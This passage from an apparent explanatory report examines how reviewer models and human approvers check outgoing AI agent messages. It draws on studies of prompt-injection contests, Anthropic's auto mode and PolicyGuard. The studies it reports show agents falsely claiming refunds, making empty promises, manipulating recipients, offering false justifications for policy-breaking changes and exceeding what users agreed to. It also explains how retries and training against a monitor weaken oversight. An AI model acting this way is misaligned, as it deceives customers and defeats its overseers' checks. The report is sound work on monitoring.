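The poor results for commands may not carry over to messages, because messages are arguably easier to judge. Anyone who knows the shop can understand its emails, and the full text is in front of them. A command may take a specialist to understand, and its effect may not be visible in the command itself. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. The high rejection rate for Claude's plans also suggests that people engage with a readable text when it describes something they care about.

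Mistakes in an email are often easier to miss than mistakes in a command, because a false email reads as smoothly as a true one. In several of the studies that Hu and colleagues reviewed, patients and even clinicians often couldn't tell AI replies from human ones. Sarah Preum, who co-wrote an analysis of more than 146,000 portal conversations, said in a release that "AI can sound like a doctor but not think like one" (quoted in the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *AI drafts for patient portal replies*). Participants in the persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues were also poor at spotting false claims.

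The two arguments are about different kinds of harm. An employee who knows the 30-day rule needs only the message to see that the promise "We will refund you in full" is wrong on day 45. She may also notice the pressure in "I would pick a replacement today", although she may have read that line too often for it to stand out. She can't tell whether "Your refund has been issued" is true without the payment record. Omissions are even harder to catch because there is no wrong sentence to notice. Only 5 of the 20 doctors flagged the draft that overlooked the child's ketoacidosis.

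Approvers can also miss an error that is in plain view. At least 13 of the 20 people, all trained to read prescriptions, let the misspelled medicine pass. Letters seem easier to understand than commands, but that helps little once an approver has stopped looking closely. No published experiment appears to have tested the same people on both, so the size of the advantage is a guess.

A shop can make better use of an employee's judgment by having software compare emails with the records and asking her something more specific than "Approve?" The questions "Does this email promise anything?" and "Does it answer what the customer asked?" would cover much of what can't be checked against the records. She would have to read the email to answer them properly, though a tired employee could still click through. She has time for both questions if she reviews only the 80 free-text emails, at 45 seconds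 each, but not if she reviews all 400, at 9 seconds each.

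## Review by a second model

A reviewer model is a second language model that reads each message before the agent sends it and allows it, blocks it or passes it to a person. It can check 400 emails a day, which is more than an employee has time to read carefully. Two rates measure how well it works. The miss rate is the share of harmful messages it lets through, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless messages it stops.

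### From draft to decision

At the shop, a review could go like this:

1. The agent calls `send_email`, and the gate holds the call and checks the envelope.
2. The shop's software collects the body, the conversation so far, the order and payment records and the refund policy, and gives them to the reviewer.
3. The reviewer answers set questions about the email or estimates the probability that it is harmful.
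4. The software compares the result with a threshold and either sends the email or blocks it.
5. After a block, the agent receives the reason and may try again. After several blocks, an employee takes over.

The reviewing model can be asked specific questions. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) uses a model to grade a service agent in refund conversations. The grader states separately whether the agent pushed store credit, disclosed that a card refund was available, and used pressure or urgency. If it finds a false claim, it must quote the words that contradict the policy. The quote is useful because a shop employee can check it in seconds.

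The threshold depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let `p` be the probability that an email is harmful, `H` the cost of sending a harmful one and `D` the cost of stopping a harmless one. Blocking is cheaper on average when

`p > D / (D + H)`

If a harmful email costs the shop $120 and a needless delay costs $5, the shop should block any email the reviewer rates as more than 4% likely to be harmful. This assumes the reviewer's probabilities are accurate, so that about four in a hundred emails rated 4% are harmful. The shop can only check this by testing the reviewer on the shop's own emails.

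Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that software can avoid both kinds only if an algorithm can decide whether a text violates the policy. The proof assumes that the model can write texts of any length. If emails have a maximum length, there are finitely many possible emails. A complete list of the forbidden ones would then be a perfect guard, but nobody could write that list.

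### Small classifiers and large models

The reviewer can be a small classifier trained to sort texts into categories such as "safe" and "unsafe", or a large model that reads the policy and reasons about the case. *guardscope* (2026) lists products of both kinds. Llama Guard is a dedicated screening model, while ShieldAgent extracts rules from policy documents and checks an agent's series of actions against them.

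The best comparison of text classifiers with model judges uses incoming email. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest in which 839 people wrote emails meant to make a simulated email assistant send a message its user hadn't asked for. In the first phase, 25,323 submissions got the assistant to call its email tool. Two versions of a commercial text classifier detected 60% and 68% of these, and a large model acting as judge detected 99.4%. At the settings used, neither method flagged any of the harmless test emails.

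Teams that eventually beat a defence needed an average of 89 attempts against the classifier and 506 against the judge. In a second phase with newly written attacks, the two classifiers' detection rates fell to 43% and 49%, while the judge's was 96.5%. Abdelnabi and colleagues explain that an attack can look like any other request because ordinary work emails also contain instructions. The judge cost much more to run than the classifiers.

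The judge's advantage over a classifier that reads only the text probably extends to outgoing messages, because their text gives the classifier even less information. "Your refund has been issued" has the same wording whether it is true or false. But the 99.4% figure doesn't extend to outgoing messages. An injected command is unrelated to the user's task, which a judge can notice, whereas a false refund report looks like thousands of true ones.

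Some developers already review replies before users see them. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) considers four designs for such a check, including a small classifier trained for the purpose. It chooses a general language model because that offered the best balance of speed, simple deployment and suitability for different agents.

### Anthropic's auto mode

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the classifier that replaces human approval in Claude Code. Low-risk actions, such as reading a file or editing one inside the project, skip the review. For all other actions, the classifier first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the same model reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step before it decides.

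Anthropic tested this on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents, 52 real cases in which an agent went beyond what the user wanted, and 1,000 invented attempts to steal data.

| | Ordinary actions stopped | Real overreach missed | Invented data theft missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First look only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both looks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The 17% figure is uncertain because it represents only about nine actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. For example, it might treat a vague request to tidy up some code changes as permission to overwrite the history of those changes.

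When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software asks the user.

The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's commentary, so that the agent can't argue for a bad action, and the results of tool calls, because injected commands usually arrive there. Both precautions are hard to apply to email. The body of an email is part of the tool call, so the reviewer has to read the agent's prose. If the agent writes that a refund has gone out, the reviewer can't check this without the order record, which is a tool result.

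The shop can avoid the second problem by having its own software fetch the record from the database. The software should pass the reviewer only fields such as dates, amounts and payment status, since a delivery note written by a customer could contain an injected command. The first problem remains, because the reviewer can't judge the email without reading it.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety startup, tested auto mode by inserting synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic then strengthened the reviewer, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository was public. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Apollo had never shared, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but it missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, so neither miss rate estimates how often the reviewer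 fails in normal use. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps, but these results all come from the coding agent.

### Checking an agent against a service policy

*POLICYGUARD* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) describes a reviewer that is closer to the shop's case. The reviewer checks a customer-service agent against a company's written policy whenever the agent tries to change a record. It receives the proposed call, the conversation, the policy and a checklist that a model drew up from the policy in advance. It marks each requirement as met or not met, then passes or blocks the call. If it blocks the call, it sends the agent a short message about what is missing, for example that the agent must offer travel insurance before booking the flight.

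Kang and colleagues tested PolicyGuard with simulated airline customers on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. The table gives the share of 50 tasks that each agent completed correctly in all four attempts.

| Agent | Alone | With PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 46% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 60% |

With so few tasks, some of the individual gains could be due to chance, but the pooled results support an overall improvement. Most of the improvement came from the 24 tasks in which the agent should refuse a request. The three agents got 18, 23 and 18 of these right every time on their own, and all 24 with PolicyGuard. On the 26 tasks that required a change, only Claude improved, from 13 to 15. The gains in retail and telecom were about one percentage point each.

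The reviewer was the same model as the agent, so the improvement can't be explained by a stronger model. When GPT 5.4 reviewed its own calls with the same policy and checklist, its score rose by 4 points instead of 12. A separate review seems to help more than self-review, though this comparison used only one model.

The reviewer also needed to see the conversation. Kang and colleagues tested a version without the checklist and removed the dialogue from the reviewer's input. The reviewer allowed no changes in 104 runs on tasks that required one, presumably because it couldn't see that the customer had agreed.

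PolicyGuard doesn't check what the agent writes to the customer. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could promise a refund without calling a tool, in which case the reviewer would not run. They suggest reviewing every turn where this matters, which requires more calls to the reviewer. The shop would have to review every turn to stop the promise on day 45.

### The refund emails, with and without the records

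Suppose the shop's reviewer sees the customer's request, the policy and one of the four replies. The table shows what a competent reviewer could conclude with and without the order and payment records.

| Reply | Without the records | With the records |
|---|---|---|
| The correct refusal | fits the policy if the stated delivery date is right | correct |
| The false report | looks routine | false, because the shop has made no payment |
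| The promise | allowed or not, depending on the delivery date | breaks the policy |
| The slanted email | doesn't answer the question and hurries the customer | the same, though its facts are true |

The reviewer can decide the first three cases by checking the records. Without them, it couldn't tell the correct refusal from the false report, and would block or send both depending on how cautious it was. The slanted email requires judgement even with the records, which might make it look better because they confirm that stock is low and that the customer can only have an exchange. The reviewer therefore needs to be asked, as suggested for human approvers, whether the email answers what the customer asked.

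A better model can't make up for a missing record. Suppose half of all emails saying "Your refund has been issued" are true. A reviewer that sees only this sentence can do no better than rate every such email 50% likely to be true, and its average squared error is then 0.25. With the payment record, the error can be zero. Kang and colleagues prove a general version of this for reviewers that see only a tool call. Let `A` be the call, `H` the history and `p(H, A)` the probability that the call is acceptable given both. The extra error from ignoring the history is at least

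`E[Var(p(H, A) | A)]`

This is the average amount by which the right answer varies between histories that lead to the same call, so it is zero only if the history never changes the right answer for a given call.

### Mostly false alarms

Even an accurate reviewer can stop more harmless messages than harmful ones. Suppose the shop's agent writes 10,000 emails, 1% of which are harmful, and the reviewer misses 10% of the harmful emails and stops 2% of the harmless ones. It would then stop 90 harmful emails and 198 harmless ones.

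| | Stopped | Sent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 288 stopped emails, or 31%, are harmful. At 400 emails a day, this amounts to about 12 blocks a day, of which eight are false alarms. If only 0.1% of the emails were harmful, the same reviewer would stop about 209, and just nine of them, or 4%, would be harmful. With `h` for the share of harmful emails, `m` for the miss rate and `f` for the false alarm rate, the share of stopped emails that are harmful is

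`h(1 − m) / (h(1 − m) + (1 − h)f)`

An employee who checks the blocked emails will therefore spend most of her time on harmless ones, which invites approval fatigue.

Auto mode's second look addresses this problem. If auto mode's rates for coding actions applied to these emails, the first look would block 93 harmful emails and 842 harmless ones. After the second look, 83 harmful and 40 harmless emails would remain blocked. Compared with using the first look alone, the shop would spare about 800 customers a delay but send ten more harmful emails. That could be acceptable if those emails are slightly pushy but not if they falsely report refunds, so the shop may want a different threshold for each question.

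### Tests on outgoing messages

Researchers have published few tests of how well reviewers catch outgoing messages that mislead, manipulate or promise too much. For promises, the closest test is in *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026). An empty commitment is a promise that the agent has no means of keeping, such as "I will remind you tomorrow" from an agent that runs only when the user writes.

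Their checker first uses a model to extract each promise, without giving it the list of the agent's tools. Fixed rules then compare the promise with the agent's tools and the calls it has made, and a model handles the unclear cases. The checker also looks for false reports, such as "Reminder set" when the agent has set no reminder. Measured against human labels, it caught 92% of the replies with one of these faults, and 69% of the replies it flagged had one. Its typical false alarm was a polite refusal or a clarifying question that it mistook for a promise.

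The researchers chose suspicious replies for half of their sample. In ordinary traffic with fewer bad replies, a larger share of the alarms would be false. The method still suits the shop, because it can flag "We will refund you in full" when the agent has made no refund call. It could also catch "A colleague will call you back" from an agent that can't notify anyone.

The best evidence on lies and manipulation comes from the simulated vending business. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,583 emails that competing agents sent one another. A model classified each email, and software compared the claims it extracted with the simulation's log. Together they flagged 12.6% of the emails for falsehoods, manipulation, threats or attempts to fix prices.

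Li and colleagues repeated the process with models from two other companies, and the verdicts matched the original ones on 93% and 94% of the emails. Much of that agreement was easy to reach because about 87% of the emails were neutral. On flagged emails, pairs of models agreed only 73% to 75% of the time. Most disagreements arose because one model missed a claim that the software could have checked. Much of the rest concerned manipulation, which is harder to define than a false claim.

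These emails went to other agents, not to people. The main human check covered only 50 emails, and the person who labelled them had also written the definitions. The study is therefore better evidence of how consistent the models are than of how often they are right.

*An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues, 2026) is a possible source of test cases for a reviewer model. In the benchmark, 19 models attempted 41 business tasks, each designed to tempt the agent into a mistake. In 290 of 2,304 runs, the agent made a false claim about an action or a record, typically telling a customer or colleague that a change had gone through after the system had refused it. Software and people graded the runs, so the results don't show how well a reviewer model would catch such claims.

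Several of the tasks have a "safe twin" that looks the same but has a different correct answer. In one pair, a customer claims that the company has approved a credit, and this is true only in the safe version. Pairs like this would also be a good test for a reviewer, because a reviewer that blocked everything would get the safe half wrong. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) describes a support agent whose developers test its output filter on customer messages paired with good and bad replies. The shop could give its reviewer the same refund confirmation twice, once with a matching payment on record and once without.

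### Shared blind spots

Agreement between models doesn't show that they are right. In the vending study, models from three companies largely agreed, yet all three found fewer bad emails than human labeling did. Another 69 emails passed both the model's review and the check against the log, although the sending agent's reasoning showed that it was knowingly misrepresenting something.

Models that learn from similar text may overlook similar things, and a reviewer can also repeat mistakes in its sources. For example, a model wrote PolicyGuard's checklist from the airline's policy and a model reviewed it, but when Kang and colleagues checked it by hand, they found that it allowed three free bags where the policy allowed four. It also left out one of the policy's 43 requirements. The shop can guard against such mistakes by having a person compare the checklist with the policy once, which is quick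 because the policy rarely changes.

The agent's own messages can mislead the reviewer too. In the service conversations studied in *The Agent Knew* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026), agents gave the customer a false justification before 26% of 227 changes that broke the policy. A reviewer that trusted the conversation might accept such a justification. PolicyGuard partly addresses this problem by instructing the reviewer to trust facts from tool results, not the user's claims.

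### Retries and training

Letting the agent rewrite a blocked email helps if the agent has made a mistake, because feedback such as "The payment system lists no refund" shows it what to correct. But the shop should limit retries, which carry the same risk as with a human approver. Even if the reviewer misses only 10% of harmful versions, independently each time, at least one of three will get through about 27% of the time.

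Tang and colleagues had models rewrite the replies that their checker flagged. For small models without tools, the share of faulty replies fell from 45.9% to 3.4%. The true improvement may be smaller, because the same checker scored the rewritten replies and would have passed a rewrite that kept the promise but hid it better.

Training can make this problem worse through Goodhart's law. An agent rewarded for passing review can earn the reward by writing honest emails or by writing harmful ones that the reviewer doesn't recognise. Fayyazi and colleagues note that earlier research found that optimising a model against a monitor of its reasoning makes that reasoning harder to read. So if the reviewer blocks fewer emails, the agent may have improved or the reviewer may have become less useful.

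To tell the difference, the shop needs a measure that isn't used in training or retries. For auto mode, the attacks that Apollo didn't share were such a measure. Reading a random sample of the sent emails would be slow, since only 10 of the 9,712 in the example are harmful. Testing with prepared emails, like those used for the shop's human approvers, is much faster.

### When one check backs up another

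Suppose two checks examine every message and either can stop it. A harmful message gets out only if both miss it. If their mistakes are independent, the combined miss rate is

`m₁ × m₂`

In practice, the same cases are often difficult for both. In Anthropic's tester study, auto mode's reviewer stopped 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89.0%) and the testers stopped 143 (13.6%). The testers stopped only six of the 116 commands that the reviewer missed (5%), well below their overall rate. Together, the reviewer and the testers stopped 943 commands (89.6%), compared with the 90.5% expected if their decisions were independent.

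Abdelnabi and colleagues' data show the same effect between two automatic checks. Their older text classifier caught 60.4% of the attacks, and a detector that examines a model's internal activity caught 76.1%. Together they caught 89.0%, slightly less than the 90.5% expected if their misses were independent. Adding the model judge and a newer version of the detector raised this to 99.8%, so combining checks can still be worthwhile.

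Checks complement each other best when they rely on different information. Claim checking catches the false report, and an attentive employee may catch the slanted email, so together they may catch more than they would if their misses were independent.

If the employee instead sees only the emails that the reviewer has blocked, and can release them, a harmful email stays blocked only if both object to it. In the example, the reviewer blocks 90 of the 100 harmful emails. If the employee recognises half of those and releases the rest, 45 go out along with the 10 that the reviewer missed, so 55 harmful emails reach customers. The purpose of her review is to release harmless emails, and she will release most of the 198 that the reviewer blocked.

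The shop can limit the damage by deciding which blocks she may override. She could release an email that the reviewer blocked as too pushy, since that is a matter of judgement. If an email reports a refund that the payment system doesn't list, she should have to issue the refund or correct the record before the email can go out.
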